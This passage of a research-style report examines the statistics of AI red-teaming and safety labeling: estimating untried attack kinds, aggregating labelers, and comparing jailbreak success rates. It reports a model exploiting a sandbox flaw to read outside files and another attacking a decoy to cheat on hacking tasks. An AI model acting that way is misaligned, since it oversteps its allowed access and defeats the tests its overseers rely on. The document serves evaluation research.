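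The study had no outsiders for comparison, so it can't show that insiders found more. It also selected people who had reported discomfort about the stereotype, and they may have been more alert to it than other graduates of regional universities. Kim and colleagues cite somewhat more direct evidence from earlier research. In one study, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. In another, medical professionals who joined a red-teaming exercise identified clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

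Short engagements may be the only practical way to include some of these people. A doctor, for example, is unlikely to leave medicine to test chatbots. In the Korean study, distress rose sharply during the session, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 participants because of their reactions. Keeping people like these participants for months could mean asking them to provoke insults about themselves every day.

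### Estimating what the testers have missed

A developer may also want to know how many kinds of attack its testers haven't tried. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives a partial answer. The analyst sorts the attacks into clusters of similar ones and counts those that are alone in their cluster:

share of further attacks of unseen kinds ≈ f₁ ÷ n

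Here n is the number of attacks and f₁ is the number of clusters with only one attack. If 120 of 1,000 attacks are alone in their cluster, about 12% of further attacks from the same pool of testers would be of kinds not yet in the data.

Of the 1,000 attacks, 120 are the only one of their kind, so an attack picked at random has a 12% chance of matching none of the other 999. The next attack would be compared with 1,000 attacks instead of 999, which makes little difference, so its chance of being a new kind is also about 12%.

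That figure may be too low for a project with high turnover, because people tend to repeat themselves. Suppose another 180 attacks are in clusters that each contain several attacks by a single person. They don't count toward f₁, but nobody else tried those kinds either, so 300 of the 1,000 attacks are of kinds that only one person tried. If a new tester resembles the existing ones, roughly 30% of that person's attacks should be new to the dataset, compared with 12% of further attacks from the existing team.

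A developer could use this second calculation to judge whether newcomers are worth recruiting. If they all try the same obvious things, the share of attacks that are of a kind only one person tried will be small. If that share is still high after hundreds of testers, new people are still adding new kinds of attack.

Both figures depend on how finely the analyst sorts the attacks. In the Korean study, each of the six strategies appeared at least six times, so the Good-Turing estimate for new strategies is zero. If the analyst had counted each fictional scenario as a separate kind of attack, the estimate would have been much higher. The estimate is most useful for comparing cohorts whose attacks the analyst has sorted by the same rules.

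Even a careful estimate applies only to people like those who took part. Real adversaries may write in other languages, spend weeks on one request or use software to search for weaknesses. Anthropic's 2022 dataset, for example, lacked attacks that ask the model to play a malevolent character, which the company's own staff had discovered. A Good-Turing estimate from that dataset couldn't have shown how often other groups would use these attacks.

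Adversaries also don't choose their attacks at random. Someone who finds a method the testers never tried can use it for every request, so all of that person's attacks would be of an unseen kind, even if the estimated share for the testers was 1%. Hiring more people from the same marketplace would probably lower that estimate further, but might still leave the adversary's method untested.

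## Can statistics correct for labelers who leave quickly?

Statistical methods can correct many labeling mistakes if several people label the same output and make their mistakes independently. They can also identify unreliable workers without an answer key, but only if each worker has labeled enough outputs. These methods can't correct a mistake that all the labelers share.

### Majority vote

The simplest method is majority vote. If three people label an output independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever at least two of them are:

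0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90

With five such people, the figure is about 94%.

Majority vote does worse when labelers differ in ability, because it counts every label equally. Suppose one experienced labeler is right 95% of the time and two newcomers are right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three is right only about 82% of the time, so the developer would do better to use only the experienced labeler's labels.

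### The Dawid-Skene model

Giving more weight to reliable people would help, but a developer who doesn't know the correct labels can't count anyone's mistakes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way around this for medical records, where several doctors may take different histories from the same patient. Applied to safety labels, the method has four steps:

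1. Guess whether each output is harmful, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each worker's labels with these guesses to estimate how often the worker flags harmful outputs and how often they wrongly flag harmless ones. Also estimate what share of all outputs is harmful.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each output is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

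For example, suppose a worker labeled 50 outputs, 20 of which are harmful according to the current guesses. If the worker flagged 15 of those 20 and 12 of the other 30, their estimated flagging rates are 75% for harmful outputs and 40% for the rest.

Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which step 3 reverses the majority. Put in terms of safety labels, 20% of outputs are harmful, and three workers label one output as follows:

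| Worker | Share of harmful outputs flagged | Share of harmless outputs flagged | Label for this output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Harmful |
| B | 65% | 30% | Harmful |
| C | 90% | 20% | Harmless |

The chance that an output is harmful and gets these three labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. The chance that it is harmless and gets them is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability that this output is harmful is therefore:

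0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768) ≈ 0.11

C outweighs the other two partly because harmful outputs are rare in this example. If half of all outputs were harmful, the probability would be 34%, which still favors C but less strongly.

The method can also handle some dishonest workers. Someone who flags 90% of outputs without reading them has no effect on the result, because their label is equally likely whether the output is harmful or not. Someone who always gives the wrong answer is as informative as someone who is always right, because the calculation in effect reverses their labels. The contractor who deliberately picked the worst answers might therefore do little damage if their colleagues were honest. But Passonneau and Carpenter warn that the model can't recover the correct labels if too many workers do this.

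Later models estimate different things about each worker or output. MACE assumes a worker either gives the correct label or falls back on a habit, such as always clicking "safe", and estimates how often each worker falls back on the habit. GLAD estimates how difficult each output is to label, so a mistake on a borderline case counts less against the worker. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* notes that GLAD is simpler than Dawid-Skene but assumes symmetric errors. GLAD would therefore suit a labeler who misses harmful outputs as often as they flag safe ones, but not one who flags nearly everything.

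### Five labels or fifty

All these methods need to estimate each worker's reliability, and the precision of that estimate depends on how many labels the worker leaves behind. If a worker is right with probability p and answers n gold questions, the standard error of their score is:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For someone who is right 80% of the time, this is about 18 percentage points after five gold questions and 6 points after 50.

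Weighting workers by a bad estimate of their accuracy can be worse than weighting them equally. When a worker's errors are equally likely in both directions, the best weight for their label is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is their accuracy. This is 1.39 for someone who is right 80% of the time and 0.41 for someone who is right 60% of the time. The less accurate worker has an 8% chance of answering all five gold questions correctly. Their estimated accuracy would then be 100% and their weight infinite, so their label would outweigh those of any number of more accurate colleagues.

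Safety labeling makes this harder because harmful outputs are often rare. If 10% of outputs are harmful, someone who labels 50 will see about five harmful ones, so the estimate of how often they catch harm would be about as imprecise as a score on five gold questions.

Hata and colleagues predicted workers' later quality from 70 question-answer pairs per worker, whereas the occasional workers in Anthropic's 2022 project averaged fewer than 30 attacks. Even if Anthropic had known the correct rating for every attack, the standard error of such a worker's estimated accuracy would have been at least 7 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for a typical prolific worker. But most attacks were rated only by the person who wrote them, so an aggregation model would have no other ratings to compare with theirs.

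### Borrowing information from other workers

An analyst can improve a poor estimate by pulling it toward the average of the whole crowd, which statisticians call partial pooling. In a simple version:

pooled estimate = (n × worker's score + k × crowd average) ÷ (n + k)

Here k is the weight given to the crowd average, measured in gold questions, and it is larger when workers' accuracies are more alike. If the average accuracy is 80% and workers' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, k is 15 (0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² − 1). A worker who answers all five of five gold questions correctly is then estimated at 85% accuracy instead of 100%, and one who answers 50 out of 50 correctly is estimated at 95%.

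The table shows the typical error of three ways to estimate a worker's accuracy in this crowd, in percentage points.

| Gold questions per worker | Worker's own score | Pooled estimate | Crowd average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.3 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 10.0 |

With five gold questions, relying on each worker's own score is worse than assuming that every worker is average. Pooling scores across workers avoids this problem, but it is only slightly better than ignoring the scores. It makes data from short engagements safer to analyze, but it reveals little about individual workers.

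The same idea works without gold questions. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes a pooled version of Dawid-Skene as a compromise between treating every rater separately and treating them all as identical. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested it on four language datasets in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*. In one, 164 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and most labeled exactly 20 items. Majority vote was right 90% of the time, ordinary Dawid-Skene 92% and the pooled version 93%. On two smaller datasets, the choice of method made almost no difference.

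Pooling did worse on the fourth dataset, which came from an online game called Phrase Detectives. Half of its 294 players made 13 labels or fewer, while the most active made 3,395. Ordinary Dawid-Skene was right 94% of the time, compared with 89% for the pooled version and 88% for majority vote. Paun and colleagues explain that a few skilled players made most of the labels and many weaker players made the rest. The pooled version treated all players as one population, so it probably pulled its estimates of the skilled players toward those of the weaker ones.

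A safety project with a stable core and many brief helpers could have the same problem. The analyst could pool the two groups separately if the vendor discloses who belongs to each. The Phrase Detectives result suggests that high turnover does limited harm to aggregation if a few reliable people label a large share of the outputs.

The Dawid-Skene model can lose its advantage over a plain average when data are scarce. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined ratings from random groups of five language models and measured how well the result matched human rankings of summaries, chatbot replies and translations. When each model had rated only 50 items, Dawid-Skene did worse than the average on all three benchmarks. On summaries, it correlated with the human ranking at 0.501, against 0.510 for the average. With 200 items, it did slightly better than the average on two benchmarks and about the same on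 the third.

One reason is that the model has to estimate many quantities. On a five-point scale, a Dawid-Skene table has 25 cells per judge. Ahn used a model with five parameters per judge, which matched or beat the plain average at every sample size. The judges rated quality, not harm, and the differences were small. Still, a developer whose labelers leave after 50 items would have reason to prefer a yes-or-no question, or a model with few parameters, to a full error table.

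Ahn also describes how to predict whether weighting is worthwhile before anyone writes gold questions. The analyst measures how well each judge agrees with the others, then how much this agreement varies between judges. The more it varied, the more the weighted method outperformed the average.

### How many tasks each worker must do

Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, worked out what statistics can achieve when workers never come back. In their model, each worker completes one batch of yes-or-no tasks and disappears. The quality of the crowd is:

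q = average of (2p − 1)²

Here p is a worker's probability of being right. A worker who guesses adds nothing to q, and one who is always right adds the most. If every worker is right 80% of the time, q is 0.36. It is also 0.36 if 36% of workers are always right and the rest guess, although the average accuracy of all workers is then 68%.

Karger and colleagues developed a method that, like Dawid-Skene, alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the workers' reliability. The number of labels per task needed to reach a given accuracy is proportional to 1/q with this method, but can be proportional to 1/q² with majority vote.

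An extreme example shows where the difference comes from. Suppose 4% of workers know every answer and the other 96% guess, so q is 0.04. If the developer could recognize the experts, 25 labels per task (1/q) would include one expert on average. With majority vote, the experts have to outnumber the surplus of guesses that lands on one side by chance. Among ℓ labels, about 0.04ℓ come from experts, and the chance surplus is roughly √ℓ. The expert votes exceed that surplus only when ℓ is above 625 (1/q²).

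This is close to the worst case for majority vote, which gives every labeler equal weight. If all labelers are equally accurate, equal weights are already right, and a more complicated method would not improve the result.

To recognize the experts, the method needs enough answers from each worker. With ℓ labels per task and r tasks per worker, the condition is:

(ℓ − 1)(r − 1)q² > 1

Karger and colleagues found that their method could do no better than majority vote below this threshold, and that other methods, including the kind Dawid and Skene used, behaved similarly. The table gives the smallest number of tasks per worker that satisfies the condition.

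| Crowd | q | Tasks per worker, with 3 labels per task | Tasks per worker, with 5 labels per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% always right, the rest guessing | 0.36 | 5 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk workers comparing colors | 0.175 | 18 | 10 |
| 4% always right, the rest guessing | 0.04 | 314 | 158 |

The middle row is based on an experiment in which the researchers asked 28 people which of two colors was closer to a third, 50 times each, and then analyzed smaller samples of the answers. The formula predicted that weighting would start to help at about five labels per task, but in practice it started to help at about eight.

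How long such a batch takes depends on the task. In *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), people answered detailed safety questions about chatbot conversations, taking a median of two minutes per conversation. At that pace, 10 tasks would take 20 minutes and 158 would take more than five hours. A single session could therefore be enough for weighting to start helping if the crowd is reasonably good, but with a very poor crowd, most of the occasional workers in Anthropic's 2022 project, who averaged under three hours, would have left too soon.

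Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee accurate labels. The theory also assumes that all tasks are equally difficult and that workers make mistakes independently, and neither assumption is likely to hold for safety labels.

Karger and colleagues prove that, for the least favorable crowds, a developer who watches the answers arrive and sends extra labelers to the uncertain outputs can reduce the required number of labels by no more than a constant factor. They say this is because the developer can't bring good workers back, and conclude that crowdsourcing platforms need a reliable reputation system.

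### Reputation from earlier projects

A vendor that keeps records can know something about a worker before the first label. In *The Importance of Worker Reputation Information in Microtask-Based Crowd Work Systems*, Tarable, Nordio and colleagues (2016) found that even very inaccurate reputations greatly improved results when the organizer used them to assign tasks. Sorting workers into a few broad classes achieved most of the gain.

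Using the same reputations to weight votes was riskier, and accuracy fell quickly as the reputations became less reliable. For example, under the weights above, a worker with a 99% record who is really right only 60% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, more than three workers with 80% records combined. When reputations were unreliable, the best approach was to use them to assign the work and then estimate reliability again from the new answers.

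The analysis assumes that a worker's error rate stays constant during the work, and it doesn't cover how the organizer establishes workers' reputations. In safety work, contractors' records may not transfer between vendors, and an excellent record in labeling images may be a poor predictor of how well someone judges medical advice.

### Workers who improve or tire

The standard models give each worker fixed error rates, which would be wrong for someone who learns the policy in the first week or stops concentrating in the fourth hour. Several researchers have built models that let reliability change. Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider (2010), in *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy*, tracked annotators' accuracy quite well without gold questions, and got better labels than a majority vote of all the annotators gave. *Attention-Aware Answers of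 the Crowd* (2019) models the quality of a worker's labels as depending on their attention.

These models need more labels per person because they divide each worker's record into shorter periods. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) tracks changes in the error rates of volunteers who looked for exploding stars in telescope images. Its four example volunteers had each classified about 21,000 to 30,000 candidates.

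If a labeler answers 50 gold questions and improves from 80% accuracy in the first half to 90% in the second, the standard error of the difference is 10 points, as large as the improvement. An analyst usually can't tell whether a worker who leaves that soon was learning or just lucky. The analyst could instead estimate one learning curve for all newcomers, which applies partial pooling to change over time.

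### Mistakes that everyone shares

People hired together for a short project usually get the same brief instructions, and if those are wrong or incomplete, many of them will make the same mistake. Suppose the instructions don't mention that the policy allows quoting a slur to explain it, and 10% of outputs do this. If every labeler marks those outputs as harmful, the labels will be wrong however many people the developer hires.

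The Dawid-Skene model could make this worse, because it would count a veteran's correct labels on these outputs as errors and give all the veteran's labels less weight. The newcomers' agreement would also make the wrong labels look nearly certain. Gold questions can reveal the problem, but only if they include a quoted slur and if someone who knows the policy wrote the answer.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) found a misunderstanding of this kind in the DICES data. They fitted a set of simple rules to each rater's labels and compared these with rules fitted to the expert labels. The raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some consistently marked it unsafe because the user had said something harmful, even when the reply was fine.

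Other differences came from gaps in the policy. Some raters marked a reply as unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts had labeled such replies safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. Oesterling and colleagues argue for better training when raters misunderstand the policy and clearer wording when the policy is unclear. Majority vote hides which problem occurred because it produces a single label in either case.

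### Disagreement about what is harmful

Labelers sometimes disagree because they sincerely differ about what is harmful, so there is no mistake to correct. The DICES dataset is one of the best sources on this because so many people labeled the same conversations. Aroyo and colleagues had 123 people in the United States each rate all 350 conversations, then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as suspicious speed or giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation.

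Even so, the crowd's majority label differed from the expert label for 34% of conversations. The expert label was unsafe and the crowd's was safe for 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true for 4%. With 104 raters, chance can explain few of these differences, so hiring another hundred similar raters would probably not have removed them.

The rules that Oesterling and colleagues describe don't explain most of this gap, because they concern replies that raters considered unsafe and experts considered safe. The crowd may have missed harms that the experts recognized, or disagreed that they were harms. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences from rater error and poor task design.

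Inexperience may have contributed too. A rater working at the median pace spent nearly 12 hours on the conversations. The dataset includes a time stamp for every response, so researchers could check whether raters agreed more with the expert labels as they worked.

When raters sincerely disagree, aggregation tends to favor the larger group. Dawid-Skene would treat a consistent minority view as a high error rate and give it less weight. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups considered unsafe some replies that the overall majority had labeled safe. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth was flat, and the chatbot replied kindly, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters considered the reply unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

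Such disagreements make it riskier to replace labelers between one model and the next. Suppose 40% of potential labelers consider a certain answer harmful, and the developer takes the majority vote of five people chosen at random. The majority will call the answer harmful about 32% of the time. If the developer later replaces all five, the new panel will disagree with the old one about 43% of the time, even if nobody makes a mistake and the answer hasn't changed. Keeping the same panel would make the label more stable, but the label would still depend on whom the developer happened to hire.

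### AI models as labelers

Dataset builders increasingly avoid turnover by having AI models label the data. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, and *Lost in Localization* (2025), which describes a multilingual safety benchmark, both took majority votes among three language models. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) used one model to label 42,000 pairs of prompts and responses. On a sample of 1,050 pairs, the model and two people all gave the same label 90% of the time (Fleiss' kappa of 0.72). The model agreed with one of the people more often than the two people agreed with each other.

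An AI labeler can label a whole dataset without leaving, but people still have to check its work, and they may label only a few examples to do so. *Lost in Localization* chose its three models from six candidates using 50 examples labeled by six trained speakers of Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. With 50 examples, the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, the same as for an equally accurate human labeler tested on 50 gold questions. That is precise enough to reject a very poor candidate but not to rank similar ones reliably.

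Models may also share mistakes, much as workers with the same instructions do. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people relabeled prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and changed the yes-or-no label on 27.5% of them. They changed 18.7% of safe labels to harmful among adversarial prompts, which often disguise a harmful request, and 7.0% among other prompts. The researchers suggest that such disguises mislead automated labelers more than people. They chose borderline cases, so the error rate in the full dataset is probably lower.

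Aggregating judgments from people or models can improve only the labels on outputs that testers obtained. It can't supply attacks nobody tried, such as the role-play requests missing from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. If one person writes hundreds of similar attacks, adding more labels also doesn't make them independent tests.

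## Which safety claims can the data support?

A single verified attack shows that a failure exists, however long the tester had been doing the work. A developer who wants to claim that a new model is safer than the old one, or that attacks succeed at a certain rate, also needs to know who the testers were. The hardest claim to support is that no serious failure is likely to be found, because that depends on what future attackers could do.

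### Showing that a failure exists

When a tester gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, the transcript shows that the model can do so. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism of attack success rates. For example, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment it was running in, to read files outside it. The incident, which Anthropic rated as low severity, shows that the model can do this but not how often it would.

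The developer still has to check that an attack succeeded. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed and labelers are right 90% of the time. They will flag nine of the 10 successes, but also 99 of the 990 failures, so only 8% of the flagged attacks are real. An experienced reviewer can reread the 108 flagged transcripts and discard the mistakes. The labelers' errors therefore add some review time and cause the developer to miss one success, which is a small loss if other testers are likely to find the same flaw.

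Models can answer the same request differently each time. If an attack works 2% of the time, a reviewer who repeats it once will almost certainly see it fail, and even 50 repeats give only a 64% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. The original transcript, model version and settings matter more when the tester has left and can't explain what they did.

### Comparing two versions of a model

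Suppose attacks succeeded 12% of the time against the old model and succeed 8% of the time against the new one. If the developer has also replaced its testers, and the new ones are a third less effective, they would have got the same result against the old model:

12% × ⅔ = 8%

A change of testers can also hide a real improvement. If the model improves enough to cut the old testers' success rate from 12% to 8%, but the new testers are 50% more effective, the measured rate will stay at 12%. The testers and the model changed at the same time, so the data can't show which change mattered, a problem statisticians call confounding. Some workers in Anthropic's 2022 project were far better than others at drawing out harmful replies, so a difference of a third between two small cohorts is plausible.

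With 1,000 independent attacks in each round, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.3% of the time. This is strong evidence that the success rates differ, but a significance test can't show whether the model or the testers caused the difference.

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make attack success rates comparable. The rates must describe quantities that it makes sense to compare, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate must measure its quantity accurately, which they call measurement validity. In their example, a medical trial compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Even a huge trial couldn't show which treatment was better this way.

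They found a similar mismatch in an earlier study of jailbreaks, which reported a success rate of 89% for a method called Generation Exploitation and 31% for another, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. But Generation Exploitation generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one for judgment, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient had only one response per request. If each response has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

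Repeating a request can be a very effective way to get a harmful answer from a model. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model, 50 times each, with its randomness set high. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. An earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreak methods had reported an 88% success rate for the best method on the same model, though it used a different judge.

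The time given to testers can distort a comparison in the same way. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, a tester with time for 10 attempts at a request will succeed at least once 40% of the time, compared with 23% for a tester with time for five. A developer that shortened its sessions and measured success per request rather than per attempt would get a lower success rate even if the model hadn't changed.

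To avoid such mismatches, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers specify the threat they want to measure by stating what counts as success, which harmful requests are of interest, and what constraints, resources and information the attackers have. Testers' skill and experience would also belong in that description. An 8% success rate among people in their first hour and a 12% rate among people in their third month measure different threats, even if the requests are identical.

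### When the labelers change

A comparison can also fail because the judges make different mistakes on the two models. Chouldechova and colleagues give this formula for the expected attack success rate:

measured rate = (h × true rate) + (f × (1 − true rate))

Here h is the share of successful attacks that the judge recognizes, and f is the share of failed attacks that the judge counts as successes. In their example, half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But if h and f are 76% and 16% for the first model, and 90% and 30% for the second, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

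The same formula applies when a new cohort of labelers takes over. False alarms distort the measured success rate most when few attacks succeed. Suppose 2% of attacks succeed and both cohorts recognize 80% of the successes, but the old cohort wrongly flags 5% of failed attacks and the new one 10%. The measured rate will rise from 6.5% to 11.4% with no change in the model, and most of the attacks each cohort flags will be false alarms.

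Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge put a jailbreak's success rate at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the results, the rates were 64% and 36%. The researchers recommend that developers report a judge's accuracy separately for each model. For human labelers, this would mean checking each cohort on outputs from both the old and the new model, since a cohort could be accurate on one and not the other.

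### Reusing old attacks

A developer comparing two models can remove differences between testers by running the same attacks on both. OpenAI did this with the 1,810 attacks from the Gray Swan Arena, so a change of testers can't explain why the attacks worked less often against GPT-6 Astra than against GPT-5.6 Sol.

A fixed set of attacks can favor the new model if the developer chose attacks that had worked against the old one. Suppose two models are equally safe, and 100 of 1,000 attacks succeed against each, but only 40 succeed against both. A developer that keeps just the 100 attacks that succeeded against the old model will measure a success rate of 100% for the old model and 40% for the new one.

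OpenAI acknowledges a version of this problem in its fixed jailbreak tests. Attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, which OpenAI says explains those models' lower scores. OpenAI separately reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those evaluations also used prompts aimed at older models, the figures show that Astra resists known attacks better but may exaggerate how much harder it is to attack in general.

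A fixed set of attacks can't adapt to the new model, as people might have. OpenAI therefore also tested Astra with AI attackers that change their approach during a conversation, and reports an improvement there too. This is better evidence of a general improvement, especially since OpenAI had not trained Astra against those attackers.

### Estimating how often attacks succeed

An attack success rate has no meaning outside the test unless the developer also reports whose attacks it covers and how precise it is. Its precision depends on the number of attackers as well as the number of attacks, because attacks by one person tend to succeed or fail together.

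The within-person correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if knowing who wrote an attack doesn't help predict whether it succeeded, and 1 if each person either always succeeds or always fails. The effective sample size, the number of independent attacks that would carry as much information, is approximately:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n ÷ k − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of attacks and k is the effective number of attackers, as defined earlier. With 1,000 attacks by 50 people who contribute equally and a correlation of 0.2, this gives:

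1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 208

The correction matters even if every attack fails. When none of n independent attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 3 ÷ n. If the true rate were any higher, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 independent attacks, the bound is 0.3%. With an effective sample size of 208, it rises to about 1.4%.

The table shows how the result depends on the number of people who share the 1,000 attacks, with the same correlation of 0.2.

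| People | Attacks per person | Effective sample size | Upper bound if no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 48 | 6.0% |
| 50 | 20 | 208 | 1.4% |
| 200 | 5 | 556 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Adding attacks by the same people helps less and less. However many attacks they make, 50 people cannot provide an effective sample size above 250 (50 ÷ 0.2). Short engagements have an advantage here because the same budget pays for more people. But if all those people are in their first hour, the developer will get a precise estimate of how often beginners succeed, which could be far below the rate for experienced attackers.

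The developer can't estimate the correlation from a round in which every attack failed. Such a round shows no differences between people, so the results would look the same whether the correlation was 0 or 0.9. The estimate has to come from other data, such as an earlier round with some successes, and it may not apply to a better-defended model. For 1,000 failed attacks by 50 people, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.6% with a correlation of 0.05 and 3.1% with a correlation of 0.5.

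The correction is also only approximate when successes are very rare. If people's success rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modeling proportions, the bound in the main example is about 0.8% instead of 1.4%. An analyst who reports a single figure should therefore say which assumptions produced it.

Clustering can make even a very large dataset imprecise. Anthropic's 2022 project collected 38,961 attacks, but the effective number of attackers was at most about 77. If the correlation between attacks by the same attacker were 0.2, the effective sample size would be at most about 380, and the margin of error on the 35% success rate would be about 5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 if all the attacks were independent.

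The apparent fall from 12% to 8% also becomes less convincing. If 50 people made the 1,000 attacks in each round, a difference that large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. This calculation accounts for chance differences in who is available when the developer recruits twice from the same pool, but not for changes in the pool itself, such as the best testers leaving after the vendor cuts pay.

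The requests must also be ones that the model should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that other researchers had used to compare jailbreaks. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the 10 prompts about political activities, only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Models complied with 31% to 52% of the full set without any jailbreak, but that is weak evidence about their safety if many of the requests were acceptable.

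Even an accurate rate of this kind doesn't show how often ordinary users will encounter harmful output, because testers try to cause failures and most users don't. OpenAI likewise warns that the error rates in its tests on challenging conversations don't represent average use, because it built the tests from cases that its existing models handled poorly.

### When testers find nothing

The bug bounty for Claude Fable 5 ran for over 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, but that result does not rule out a success rate that would matter after release. If success were equally likely in every hour of work, the 95% upper bound would be about three universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours. Attackers might spend 10,000 hours on the model after release, and at that rate they would find about 30. The true rate could be far lower, but it would take more testing to show that.

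Clustering weakens the bound further, and the bound applies only if future attackers resemble the participants. If each participant worked for only an hour, the result would also provide almost no evidence about attacks that take a day to develop.

OpenAI is similarly cautious about a test in which a model working on very hard hacking problems could cheat by breaking into a decoy. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI says this result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority, since the test covered only two planted services in unusually difficult tasks.

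### From testers' hours to a risk estimate

A developer that wants to claim a serious failure is unlikely therefore needs more than a null result. One option is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a hypothetical developer could turn testers' effort into an estimate of risk:

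1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent what someone would ask while pursuing a particular route to large-scale harm.
2. Testers try to get the protected model to fulfill these requests. The developer records how many requests each person has fulfilled after a given amount of time.
3. The developer adds time for obstacles that it studies separately, such as account bans, and extrapolates the results.
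4. The developer adds the time needed to evade the safeguards to the time an attacker would need with an unprotected model. It then estimates how many attackers would persist for that long.

The estimate of harm has three parts:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per successful attempt × average chance of success

The AI model's own contribution is the harm expected with the model minus the harm expected without it. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the harm and the attackers' persistence, but testers supply the figure for how long the safeguards delay an attacker.

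For example, suppose an attack takes 200 hours with an unprotected model, and testers need another 300 hours to get past the safeguards. Suppose also that the share of attackers who would persist for t hours is e^(−t ÷ 200). The safeguards would reduce the share who persist long enough from 37% to 8%. But if the testers were only half as fast as real attackers, the safeguards would add only 150 hours, and 17% of attackers would persist long enough, about twice the developer's estimate.

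The safety case rules out this mistake by assuming that the testers are more competent on average than the attackers they represent, and that they have competitive resources and good reason to succeed. The attackers are novices, which Clymer and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Testers therefore don't have to be the world's best experts, but crowdworkers who have never tried to jailbreak a model might not meet even this standard.

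Short engagements also make it hard to estimate how safeguards would hold up against longer misuse attempts. Clymer and colleagues count an effort as a misuse attempt only if it takes more than two weeks. If a tester fulfills no requests in three hours, the developer learns that the safeguards can withstand that person for three hours. Any figure for the following two weeks is an extrapolation. If people need several hours to learn how a model responds, as in the earlier example of dividing 50 hours of testing, the extrapolation could badly overstate the protection.

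Clymer and colleagues let the red team search for months while the model is in use. They also let testers look for jailbreaks online and buy them on black markets, because a novice could do the same. The developer therefore needs testers long after the release, though not necessarily the same ones throughout.

Long engagements have a drawback too, since testers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for results, and removing those who perform much worse than the others. They add that a diverse group explores more kinds of attack, which is a reason to also include participants from a public bounty program.

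The premise also fails if the safeguards have adapted to the testers' habits, as the hate speech detector did. In the proposed safety case, the developer therefore doesn't train on red-team requests, except to patch vulnerabilities as it would for a deployed model.

Even with better testers, the other inputs would remain unreliable. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The calculation also assumes that the developer has time to respond. In one simulation, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable limit after someone released a universal jailbreak, so a developer that acted within a month would be in time. If an attacker could cause the same harm within days, the argument would fail even with excellent testers.

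### Official requirements for evaluators

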